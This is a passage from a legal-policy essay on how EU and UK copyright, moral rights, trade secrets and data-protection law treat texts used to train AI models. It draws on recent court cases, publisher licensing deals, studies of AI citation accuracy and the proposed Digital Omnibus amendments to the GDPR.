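On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London decided Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, had accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about the images the generator produced, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

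Getty's remaining copyright argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but she held that the model was not one, because it did not store the photographs and never had. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over generated images that showed its watermark. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

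The two courts seem to disagree about whether a model is a copy of its training data, but they considered different evidence. GEMA persuaded the Munich court that the lyrics were in the model. Getty argued only that making Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright, not that the model contained its photographs. The English judgment also leaves open whether training a model in the United Kingdom would be lawful. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* calls key issues unresolved, presumably including this one. British law has a mining exception only for non-commercial research, so a commercial developer that trained a model there could not rely on anything like Article 4.

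Together, the cases show that where a model is trained and whether it can reproduce a work are very important. Neither claimant sought protection for a style, a theme or a technique.

### Like Company v Google

Only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 4 means for the whole EU, and its first case on generative AI is Like Company v Google (C-250/25). Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's summary of one of its articles. In April 2025, a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google.

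In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the use that the publisher's right covers. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had earlier called the link between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best".

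Szpunar answered the hypothetical questions anyway, in case the Court disagreed. He thinks the mining exception generally allows developers to use protected works to train a language model. That would be a serious setback for authors who have not opted out. But in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his answers are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

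Szpunar's view is hard to reconcile with Meese's account of the Munich judgment, in which the exception does not extend to training. It fits better with the narrower account, because a general rule for training could still exclude works that the model memorises. An Advocate General's reading of EU law usually carries more weight than a regional court's, though neither binds the Court of Justice. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026. If it accepts Szpunar's advice, it will leave the training question for another case.

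Szpunar applied the distinction between facts and expression to the chatbot's answers. A press publisher has no monopoly on the news. The chatbot may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that a user no longer needs to read the original, or if it got the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against such use.

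The press publishers' right does not cover a forum comment, and the directive also excludes scientific journals from that right, so the hydrologist would have to rely on her ordinary copyright. A court might well apply the same distinction there, in which case a chatbot could find her comment online and explain the method to a user without copying her expression.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion rests on 34 claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with Google, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. If news publishers have trouble refusing, an engineer with one comment has even less power to negotiate.

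The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy in which multinationals license the content and sell AI as a service, while questions about creators' consent and their share of the revenue remain unresolved. A victory for publishers would not necessarily give authors a say over the use of their work or a share of the revenue.

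### The right to be named

Authors also have moral rights, which protect their connection with a work rather than its commercial value. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, an author may "claim authorship of the work" and object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation, even after transferring the economic rights.

Article 6bis is the closest that copyright comes to a right of credit, and it applies only to works. It gives the hydrologist a right to claim authorship of her comment, but not to claim invention of the method. An engineer who explains the method in a textbook without mentioning her is the author of that explanation. The omission may be plagiarism by academic standards without infringing her copyright.

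Copyright would be difficult to apply if it covered ideas. A court can compare two texts to see whether one copies the other. To decide who originated a method, it would have to work out who thought of each part first and whether others came up with it independently. Patent offices do something similar, but only for inventions that someone has applied to protect and described in precise claims.

Even for texts, the right to be named varies between countries, because the EU has not harmonised moral rights. German and French authors keep their moral rights when a publisher takes over the economic rights. Authors in the United Kingdom normally have to assert the right to be named before they can enforce it. TRIPS requires countries to follow most of the Berne Convention but not Article 6bis, which covers moral rights, so one country cannot use the World Trade Organization to make another enforce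 that article.

### What happens when a developer removes the name

Removing the hydrologist's name does not affect her copyright, so the developer still needs her permission or an exception to copy her work. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the developer's obligations towards her may end if it can no longer identify her.

It is less clear whether removing her name breaches her right to be named. Her case is strongest if readers see her work without her name, as they would if the developer published the corpus or a chatbot displayed a substantial passage of her comment uncredited. Her case would be weaker if only the developer's software processed the copy, because the developer could argue that nobody is misled about who wrote it.

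EU law also protects rights-management information, which includes electronic information that a rightholder attaches to a work to identify its author. Article 7 of the 2001 copyright directive forbids people to remove such information knowingly and without authority, or to distribute works from which someone has removed it. A byline could qualify, but the person removing it must know, or have reason to know, that doing so will enable or conceal copyright infringement. If Article 4 makes the copying lawful, there may be no infringement to conceal. A developer that deletes names to protect privacy could also argue that it didn't intend to enable or conceal infringement, although the test depends on what it knew or had reason to know, not on its motive.

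The 2001 directive lets countries permit quotation for purposes such as criticism, but anyone who relies on this exception must name the source and author unless that is impossible. The mining exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 directive contain no such condition. An engineer who quotes two of the hydrologist's sentences in a review therefore has to name her, but a company that relies on a mining exception to copy all 600 words for training a model does not.

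### The three forms of the comment

If the comment enters the corpus with her name on it, the developer has copied a protected text. In Szpunar's view, Article 4 probably allows the copying unless she or someone acting for her has validly reserved the right. If the developer ignores a valid reservation, she can sue for infringement. She would not need to show that the text relates to her or that anyone can identify her, but she would have to prove that the developer copied it. Her damages might be no more than a modest licence fee.

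If the developer copies the comment word for word, omitting her name does not change her economic rights. She may also have a claim over the missing name, depending on the country and on whether the public can see the copy. Keeping a dated version of the comment would help her prove that she wrote it, particularly if the forum later closes.

If the corpus contains only another engineer's restatement of the hydrologist's method, she has no copyright in that text. The engineer does, and could opt out of mining or license the text. The engineer might then be paid for a text whose value lies mostly in the hydrologist's idea. She would have a copyright claim only if the restatement followed her wording or the structure of her argument closely enough to reproduce her expression.

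A developer that has a language model rewrite her comment falls between the second and third forms. It must copy her text to have it rewritten, and that copying needs permission or an exception. The new version may also infringe if it keeps recognisable parts of her expression. A thorough rewrite would keep her method but leave her no copyright claim over the result.

### Proposals to pay authors

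The European Parliament wants to go further than the present exceptions. In March 2026 it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its summary. In the resolution, Parliament calls current copyright law insufficient and asks the Commission to create a licensing framework. It also supports voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual creators as well as large companies, and a list of opt-outs managed by the EU's intellectual property office.

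Parliament also asks the Commission to look for a way to pay authors for past uses, but rejects a single global licence for a flat fee. Developers would have to provide an itemised list of the protected works they used. If a developer did not meet its transparency obligations, the courts would presume that it had used a claimant's work until it proved otherwise, which would help the hydrologist a good deal.

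The resolution is not law, and only the Commission can propose the legislation called for in the resolution. The Commission called for evidence on 13 May 2026, and MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reported that a targeted proposal could follow in early 2027. The Commission asked whether rightholders have enough information about training data and whether licensing needs more support. In September it opened a more detailed consultation on AI, piracy, performers' pay and research, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

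Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules* says that the Commission is considering a right for scientific authors to publish their research independently of the publisher's version, under certain conditions. This would give researchers more freedom to share their articles, but it would not by itself give them any of what a publisher earns from AI licences. A freely available version might also be easier for developers to mine.

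Pressure for legislation has continued. On 17 November, Germany and ten other member states called for new copyright rules for the age of AI (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). On 1 December, a recommendation from the European Parliament passed by 21 votes with three abstentions. It calls for the Commission to build its AI strategy for the cultural sector around human creativity (Schlinger, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*, 2026).

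Licensing is unlikely to benefit someone like the hydrologist. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from a European digital policy group, argues that licensing deals are between the largest developers and the largest rightholders, and that even a well-functioning market could not cover most training content. It proposes a collective payment mechanism tied to training. The French AI company Mistral had already called for a European levy. Creative Commons also favours a levy, but wants the money to go into a fund for open information, without creating a right to payment for individual authors.

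Authors can also keep a right to payment after they transfer their copyright. Belgium gives authors and performers who have assigned their rights an unwaivable right to be paid directly by streaming and content-sharing services. In an opinion of 19 November, Advocate General Szpunar said that EU law does not in principle prevent this, but that some of the Belgian rules are incompatible with EU law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). The Belgian law does not concern AI training, but a similar right would be valuable to academics, who often transfer their copyright to a publisher.

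None of these proposals would create a right in ideas. Parliament's resolution refers throughout to works and other protected subject matter. The hydrologist could receive levy money for her comment, but not for a textbook passage in which someone else explains her method. A fund like the one Creative Commons proposes might help the forum where she posted the comment, and nobody would have to decide who originated which idea.

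### The case for leaving ideas free

The usual argument for leaving ideas outside copyright is that new work depends on old work. The hydrologist did not invent flood models or the idea of calibrating them. If earlier engineers had owned those ideas, she would have needed their permission to propose an improvement, and anyone improving on her method would need hers. Copyright would make such control especially strong because it arises without examination and lasts for decades after the author's death. A patent lasts 20 years at most, and the inventor must show that the invention is new and not obvious.

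A right over ideas would also be harder to enforce than a right over texts. Several specialists often reach the same idea at about the same time, and a method that many people have refined has no obvious owner. Large companies could more easily afford to claim and defend broad ideas than individual engineers could. A right meant to protect the hydrologist from an AI developer might therefore expose her to claims from the developer.

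AI weakens one part of this argument. When engineers learn a method from her comment, they also learn who proposed it, and she may gain a reputation, clients or a better job. A chatbot can pass on the method to thousands of people who never see her name. Parliament fears that competition from AI will lead creators to disengage, and specialists may likewise stop explaining their methods in public if they get nothing in return.

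That is a good reason to look for ways to pay or credit contributors, but not to give each of them a veto over an idea. Szpunar remarks in Like Company that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's implications. A levy could support the forums and journals in which specialists publish, and developers could link their chatbots' answers to those sources when they know them. Both measures would leave other engineers free to use the hydrologist's method on their own rivers.

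## Scholarly works licensed to AI developers, and work done for an employer

If the hydrologist had published her calibration method in an academic book instead of on a forum, she would probably have given the publisher her copyright or an exclusive licence. The publisher could then decide whether an AI developer may use her text. If she had written it up for an engineering firm, the firm would usually make that decision.

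### Taylor & Francis and Microsoft

Informa, a British company that mainly runs trade events, owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, whose imprints include Routledge. In May 2024 it told investors that it had given Microsoft non-exclusive access to its "Advanced Learning" content, mainly books, to improve AI systems. Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million and further sums in 2025, 2026 and 2027. According to the announcement, reproduced in DirectorsTalk's *Informa PLC delivering growth and momentum, strong operating performance*, the two companies agreed to limit verbatim extracts and recognised the importance of detailed citations. They would also work on automated citation and on "expert agents" for authors and librarians.

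In its half-year results that July, Informa (2024) disclosed a second, unnamed AI partner and raised its forecast for the year's income from AI partnerships to more than $75 million. It said the partners would use archive content to help train large language models, and that authors would earn additional royalties from the deals.

Many authors found out about the Microsoft deal by chance. Ruth Clemens, a lecturer in modern English literature at Leiden University, told The Bookseller that she had heard about it by word of mouth. She objected that the deal reduced research to "raw content" and that authors had not been notified or given a chance to opt out. The publisher replied that the deal protected the integrity of authors' work and their right to royalties under their own contracts. A spokesman declined to comment further when The Bookseller asked whether authors could opt out.

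Janet Salmons, who had three books with the publisher, got a clearer answer. In *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI*, Salmons (2024) says an editor told her that the deals were consistent with the publisher's author agreements, and that its standard contracts did not let authors opt out of a specific use of their content. Another editor later said both AI companies already had her books and it was too late to withdraw them. Salmons replied that she could not have agreed to this use because large language models did not exist when she signed.

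The publisher's argument depends on how broadly a contract describes the rights the author gives up. In *AI Licensing* (2025), Ben Denne, who runs the academic books programme at Cambridge University Press, told Authors Alliance that Cambridge's contracts let it license derivative uses, and that this clause "technically" covered AI. Cambridge still decided to ask its authors, because nobody had foreseen the technology when the authors signed. Under English law, a court might well read such a clause broadly enough to cover AI. German law protects authors more, since a licence for unknown types of use must be in writing and the author can usually revoke it before the new use begins.

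The EU's 2019 copyright directive also helps authors who have transferred their rights. Article 18 entitles them to appropriate and proportionate remuneration. Under Article 19, publishers should tell them at least once a year how their work has been used and how much it has earned, although countries may exempt cases where the author's contribution is not significant. The United Kingdom, where Informa is based, left the EU without implementing these rules. Where the rules apply, they let an author ask about money from an AI licence but do not give the author a right to block the licence.

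The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, criticised publishers for signing such deals without consulting authors. It said the deals raised "copyright, moral rights and data protection questions". The Australian Society of Authors also objected to the lack of consultation. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which distributes money to British writers, complained that negotiations often left out authors' interests.

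Authors can reasonably argue that data protection law required the publisher to tell them about Microsoft. As with the referee reports, the GDPR requires a publisher that holds signed opinions to tell their authors who will receive them and any new purposes for using them, and British data protection law contains similar duties. But winning this argument would not give an author the right to keep the book from Microsoft.

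The dispute over payment is partly about the kind of work involved. Book authors usually have a royalty clause, but journal authors seldom receive royalties. Thomas Lancaster, a computing specialist at Imperial College London, told Times Higher Education that many academics do not realise how much they permit when they assign copyright. He still welcomed Microsoft's decision to pay for a licence instead of taking text wherever it could find it.

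The terms on copying and citation seem to offer authors some protection. A limit on verbatim extracts helps prevent a chatbot from replacing the book, but doesn't stop it from paraphrasing the book. The hydrologist would then depend on the citation term. In its announcement, Informa mentions only "alignment" on the importance of citations, which sounds weaker than a duty to name the author of every idea.

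Informa (2026) reported less income from these one-off sales of data access in 2025 than in 2024. In October 2026 it announced that it would either sell Taylor & Francis or make it a separate company owned by Informa's shareholders. Clarke & Esposito's *Separation* (2026) estimates that the publisher would be worth around $3.25 billion if a buyer paid ten times its annual operating profit. A buyer would also acquire the authors' contracts, so a company that an author has never dealt with could decide on the next AI licence.

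### Consent and payment at other publishers

The Bookseller reported that Wiley, another large academic publisher, completed one project for a technology company in its 2024 financial year and agreed a second. Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* puts Wiley's AI revenue at $49 million in the 2026 financial year and more than $110 million in total. The British Publishers Association expects licensing to include all major academic publishers, according to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*.

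Some university presses ask authors before licensing their work to AI developers. Cambridge requires each author to opt in, and some co-written books cannot be licensed because one author has refused. For a collection of chapters by different people, however, Cambridge asks only the editors, so a chapter by the hydrologist could go to a developer without anyone consulting her. New contracts include AI licensing by default, but Cambridge removes the clause if an author asks.

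Cambridge offers authors 20 per cent of its net revenue from AI licences. For a training deal, it divides the revenue among the books and then pays the royalty on each share. If a developer paid $5 million for 20,000 books, an equal division would assign $250 to each book, of which its author would receive $50. If a system looks up passages when it answers a question, Cambridge would pay according to how often the system used each book.

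Denne said that when a training licence ends, usually after two to five years, the developer destroys the dataset but keeps the models it has trained. It needs another licence only to train new models.

By 2025 Cambridge had consulted more than 40,000 authors and signed a deal covering part of its catalogue. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* says most authors opted in, but it does not name the customer. Denne had called attribution a "red line" and said that anything worthy of credit "in a non-AI world" should receive it. That standard would cover the hydrologist's method as well as her sentences. Denne also admitted having no easy answer to how much use of a text should require a citation, and said some companies had told Cambridge that what it wanted was impossible.

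In 2025, Johns Hopkins University Press gave its authors until the end of August to opt out of having their books licensed to AI developers, the Banner reports. Those who did not opt out could expect less than $100 per book for each licence. Those who did had to sign a clause accepting that their work "may suffer" because the press would not exercise the AI rights. The press argued that developers might already have its books from pirate websites, so a contract was the best way to limit how developers used the books. This is a sensible reason to want a contract, but it does not explain why an author's silence should count as consent.

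University of Michigan Press' *Artificial Intelligence* sets a stricter policy: the press expects to license a book for model training only if it can contact the author and the author has opted in. *The Third Option* (2026) proposes asking each author after the journal has accepted their article. That would avoid having to trace thousands of authors years later, but it would not cover articles that publishers have already licensed.

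Authors' representatives also object to how publishers share the income. An article in The Bookseller calls it "devastatingly unfair" to offer authors a proportional share of a small percentage, since the developer wants the author's words and the publisher only arranges the deal. Publishers could reply that they paid for editing and peer review, and that a developer would not negotiate with 20,000 authors individually. Both points have some force, but the second supports collective licensing without showing what share the publisher should keep.

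A deal announced in October 2026 comes closer to rewarding the use of particular work. Six publishers, including Sage and the BMJ Group, agreed to make more than 20 million papers available through Redpine, a Swedish start-up that gives AI companies access to material that is not public. According to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026), Redpine must pay both publishers and authors for each use. Redpine's system can count uses because it fetches a particular paper each time. If an AI agent fetches another paper that restates the hydrologist's method, the payment goes to that paper's publisher and authors.

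### Open licences and the duty to attribute

Authors who publish open access often keep their copyright and release the work under a Creative Commons licence. The most permissive common version, CC BY, lets anyone copy and adapt the work, even commercially, as long as they credit the author. Other versions add restrictions, such as NC, which rules out commercial use, and ND, which rules out sharing adaptations.

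A developer therefore has little reason to pay for CC BY works. UCL Press, an open-access book publisher, tells its authors that AI companies are unlikely to sign deals with publishers like it, because the content is free and the licence already covers reuse. Cambridge leaves its CC BY books out of its AI deals. In principle, an NC licence leaves the author with commercial rights to sell. But publishers often require authors to grant them those rights separately, and the publisher can then sell them.

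Whether training triggers the duty to attribute depends on the wording of the licence. Under CC BY 4.0, the duty arises when someone "shares" the work, meaning they provide it to the public in a way that needs permission under copyright. A developer that copies an article into a private corpus and trains a model on it has not shared the article. The licence also does not apply where a copyright exception already permits the use, so a developer that can rely on the EU's text and data mining exception does not have to meet the licence's conditions.

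If the developer publishes the corpus, however, it shares every article in it and has to credit the authors, which it can do by keeping their names and the licence details with each text. A chatbot that displays a substantial passage from an article probably shares that passage too. The hardest case is a model that anyone can download. Releasing it could count as sharing any passages it has memorised, if other courts follow the Munich court in treating these as copies.

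In the American case Doe v GitHub, programmers sued over an AI coding assistant, and the case concerns attribution terms in software licences. Authors Alliance expects the case to matter for CC BY too. Even if the programmers win, nobody would have to credit a method explained in new words, because CC BY covers only what copyright protects.

CC BY also lets an author ask anyone sharing the work to remove the author's name, and they must do so as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer that strips names from a corpus makes a choice between credit and anonymity that CC BY leaves to each author.

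### Credit as an academic custom

Academic custom protects ideas, which copyright does not. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which the academies' federation ALLEA revised in 2023, treats using other people's words or ideas without proper credit as plagiarism. American federal rules on publicly funded health research also count uncredited use of ideas and processes as plagiarism. An engineer who published the hydrologist's method as his own could therefore commit plagiarism without copying any of her sentences.

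The custom applies wherever the idea appeared. Scholars can cite a forum comment, a lecture or a private conversation. The European Code requires reviewers to ask permission before using ideas from the manuscripts and grant applications they assess. A reviewer who used the hydrologist's method from an unpublished paper without permission would break this rule, although the method might be neither a protected work nor, on its own, her personal data.

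To enforce these rules, a university can discipline an employee or withdraw a degree, a journal can correct or retract an article, and a research funder can refuse further grants. The EU also requires recipients of its research grants to respect the European Code. The penalties can end a career, but they affect only people who depend on those institutions, and they rarely bring the originator any money.

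An AI developer usually has no such relationship with the hydrologist or her profession. If its own researchers submit a paper on flood models to a journal, the journal's rules apply to that paper but not to a chatbot's answer to an engineer. A university could refuse to buy products that do not cite their sources, but that would be a commercial decision, not a finding of misconduct.

The duty to give credit therefore falls on the person who uses the answer. If a chatbot suggests the method and an engineer puts it in an article, the engineer is responsible for finding out where it came from. Under the European Code, hiding the use of AI in preparing a publication is also an unacceptable practice. But a note that a chatbot helped with the article does not identify the hydrologist. An honest engineer may search for the method's origin and miss the hydrologist's comment on a small forum. It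 is hard to call that plagiarism, but the hydrologist still loses the credit.

### How accurately AI systems cite their sources

In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, one of several studies of how well AI systems cite sources. They gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. Identifying an article from an extract should have been easier than tracing an idea, since the tools had the exact words to search for.

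*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pages cited in LLMs' medical answers supported the statements in those answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

A system designed for research can cite sources much more accurately. In *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (2026), Asai and colleagues report that GPT-4o on its own invented references 78 to 90 per cent of the time. Their own system, OpenScholar, searches 45 million open-access papers for relevant passages before it answers, and it cited about as accurately as human experts.

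OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it, so these error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Even with newer models, the three studies would be hard to use as evidence about credit, because they test whether a source exists, is the right document or supports a statement. A textbook that explains the hydrologist's method can pass all these tests even if it never mentions her. To credit her, the system would need to identify who first proposed the method, which often takes a specialist some time.

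Citation is also easier when a system looks something up, because it has a document to link to. When it relies on what it learned in training, it may search afterwards for a page that agrees with its answer, though the model may have learned the method elsewhere. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that tracks AI licensing deals, lists links back to the scholarly record among the terms that publishers and developers had not yet standardised.

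### Who owns work done for an employer

An employed professional often has less control than an academic author, because the employer may own the text from the start. EU law has no general rule on this. In the United Kingdom, Ireland and the Netherlands, the employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. In Germany, the employee remains the author, but the employer usually gets the rights it needs to use the work for its business. For computer programs, however, EU law lets the employer exercise all the economic rights unless the contract provides otherwise.

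Academics are a partial exception. Many universities, by custom or written policy, let them keep the copyright in their books and articles, which is why they can sign it over to publishers.

Consultants generally keep the copyright in their reports unless they transfer it, though many clients' standard contracts require a transfer. If the contract is silent, the client can normally use the report for the purpose it paid for. A water authority that commissioned the hydrologist to write a flood study could use it to plan defences. The authority would find it harder to argue that its fee also covered selling the study to an AI developer, so she should settle that point in the contract.

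The law treats inventions differently. In Germany, an employee whose patentable invention belongs to the employer is entitled to reasonable payment. The European Patent Convention also gives inventors a right to be named. These rules would probably not help the hydrologist much. The convention excludes mathematical methods as such from patents, and posting her method on a forum before applying would have destroyed its novelty in Europe.

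### Secret know-how belongs to whoever controls it

The Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) can protect a method itself, whatever words describe it. Information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- it is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

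The directive calls the person in control of a trade secret the "trade secret holder". The holder can be a company and need not be whoever had the idea. If the hydrologist develops her method as an employee of an engineering firm and the firm keeps it confidential, the firm will normally be the holder. It can license the method to an AI developer or sue someone who takes it. The directive gives her no right to payment, credit or a say in those decisions. If she posts the method on a forum without permission, the firm may have a claim against her.

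As an independent consultant, she could be the holder herself. She would have to keep the method confidential and show it to clients only under an agreement that restricts its use. If a client breached the agreement by passing the method to an AI developer, the client would be acting unlawfully, and so would the developer if it knew or should have known about the breach. She could ask a court for an injunction and damages, even if the client had rewritten the whole method.

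This gives her a stronger claim to the idea than copyright or the GDPR does, but the claim ends once the method becomes public. Others may also discover the method independently, or work it out by studying a product they lawfully possess, unless a contract forbids this. The protection works only if everyone who learns the method has a duty to keep it secret, so it suits a consultant who sells her expertise better than an academic who wants colleagues to know about her discovery.

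The directive does not, however, let employers restrict the use of experience and skills that employees have honestly acquired in the normal course of their work, so the hydrologist can take her general understanding of flood models to a new job. The line between that understanding and a secret procedure is often unclear, and it matters more if an employer records how its specialists work to train a system that can do the same.

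### Employees' data, works councils and the Enron emails

Emails and reports written at work can be personal data about the people who wrote them, as the Court of Justice's rulings on professional opinions show. An employer that gives them to an AI developer therefore needs a legal ground. Consent is seldom suitable because employees may not feel free to refuse. The employer will more likely rely on legitimate interests.

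Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. These can include agreements between an employer and a works council (a body elected by staff). The rules must protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency, data transfers within a corporate group and monitoring at work.

In a 2024 ruling on a German company (C-65/23), the Court of Justice held that works agreements must also respect the GDPR's basic principles, and that courts can fully review the agreements. The company had used real employee data to test new personnel software and had transferred more data than its works agreement allowed. In May 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee who sued €200 for loss of control over his data. A works council therefore cannot bargain away employees' data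 protection rights, though an individual may gain little from enforcing them.

In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a decision by a conciliation board, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. A council could use this power to negotiate which messages an AI system may learn from, or whether experts receive credit in an internal knowledge base. But the power depends on the risk of surveillance, so the council may have no veto if the employer exports old technical reports without names, even if those reports contain the company's most valuable ideas. Works councils usually don't protect consultants.

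Employees can also make access requests to find out what an employer has done with their data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers used such requests to learn how the company's systems affected their work, and won in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023. An engineer could ask whether her employer had sent her emails to an AI developer. However, the EU is considering limits on requests made for purposes other than data protection.

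Emails written at work can end up in AI training data, as happened with those of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The US energy regulator obtained the emails during an investigation and published them in 2003. Researchers then prepared a collection of about half a million messages from some 150 people, mostly senior managers. In 2020 the research group EleutherAI included Enron emails in the Pile, a large public training corpus, to help language models learn how people write emails. Developers used the Pile to train several models, including the Pythia family.

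The researchers removed some Enron emails when affected employees asked, but did not anonymize the collection. The employees had written the emails for colleagues, years before anyone built a large language model, and neither the employees nor Enron licensed the emails to train one. Enron's employees had less privacy than the staff of Spirit Airlines, whose messages Google agreed to have de-identified. American law governed the release of the Enron emails, so the release does not show what the GDPR would have allowed.

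## The proposal to change the definition of personal data

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend the GDPR, the EU's cookie rules and several other digital laws. The Commission's version would add to the definition of personal data. The addition would mainly affect coded texts like the comments in EDPS v SRB. In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed on a version that leaves the definition unchanged but adds an article on pseudonymised data. The bill is not yet law, and the European Parliament has not yet settled its position.

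### What the Commission proposed

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, reproduces the Commission's wording along with the first changes to it. The Commission would keep the existing sentence in Article 4(1) and add three more:

- information about a person is not necessarily personal data for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person";
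- it is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means that organisation is reasonably likely to use;
- it does not become personal data for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

A new Article 41a would let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations. The Commission would set them in an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that it adopts without a full legislative procedure. A developer that met the criteria could cite them if a regulator asked why it was not applying the GDPR.

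Another new provision, Article 88c, would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. According to the preamble, they should consider whether the processing benefits society, for instance by removing bias from a system. The preamble also lists safeguards, such as respecting technical signals that restrict AI training and giving people an "unconditional right to object". That right would help a professional author, who has to give a reason for objecting under the present Article 21.

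The Commission would also allow developers to keep some sensitive data, such as health data, that ended up in a training corpus by accident. The developer would have to try to keep such data out and would have to delete any it found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the developer would instead have to stop the data from appearing in the model's output.

The Commission would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR's articles, which currently have none. Research would have to add to existing knowledge or apply it in new ways, follow the ethical standards of its field, and aim at "contributing to the growth of society's general knowledge and wellbeing". It could also serve a commercial interest. A company that met this definition could more easily reuse data it had collected for another purpose. If informing people individually was impossible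 or took disproportionate effort, it could publish a general notice instead. The preamble gives the example of an organisation that had not expected to do research when it collected the data and no longer has people's contact details. A publisher with fifteen-year-old referee reports would fit this example.

Finally, the Commission would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Companies would need less evidence to call a request excessive than to call it unfounded, and very broad requests would count as excessive. One example of abuse is offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. A hydrologist who asked a developer whether its corpus contained her forum comment, and offered to withdraw the request for a licence fee, would fit that description.

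### Whether the new definition only records the case law

The Commission says it is clarifying the definition in line with the Court of Justice's judgments and preserving the same level of protection. This is right about the first added sentence, because the Court held in EDPS v SRB that coded data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person.

The sentence about an organisation's own means is close to the case law but slightly narrower than Recital 26 of the GDPR's preamble, which also covers means that "another person" is reasonably likely to use. A court could still treat help from someone else, such as the internet provider in Breyer, as one of an organisation's own means, but companies would gain an argument that such help does not count.

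The sentence about later recipients goes further than the Court did. Under Scania and EDPS v SRB, coded data can be personal data when a company passes it to someone who can identify people, and the company has duties too. The Commission's preamble would make the data personal "only for those third parties who have such means". If a developer that could not recognise any referees published their coded reports as a dataset, the GDPR might then apply to readers who recognised a referee but not to the developer.

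The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The two bodies also objected to the planned implementing act. They did not want the Commission to use technical rules to set the criteria for when coded data stops being personal, because those criteria also determine where the GDPR stops applying.

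The main arguments for the Commission's text are practical. A small company that wants to use coded data should not have to work out its legal position from a series of judgments, and a clear rule might encourage companies to code data properly instead of passing it on with names. These are reasons to write the Court's rule into the law, but the Commission could have done that without the sentence on later recipients.

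### How the governments rewrote the bill

Member states' governments negotiate laws in the Council of the EU, whose presidency passes to another country every six months. According to the Council's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026), the working group on the bill met seven times between January and June, and the presidency put forward five compromise texts.

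The first compromise removed the new definition and Article 41a. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports that several governments had regarded the revision as a "substantial change". The February draft replaced the implementing act with guidelines that the EDPB would write on how to code data effectively and when coded data may no longer be personal for certain organisations.

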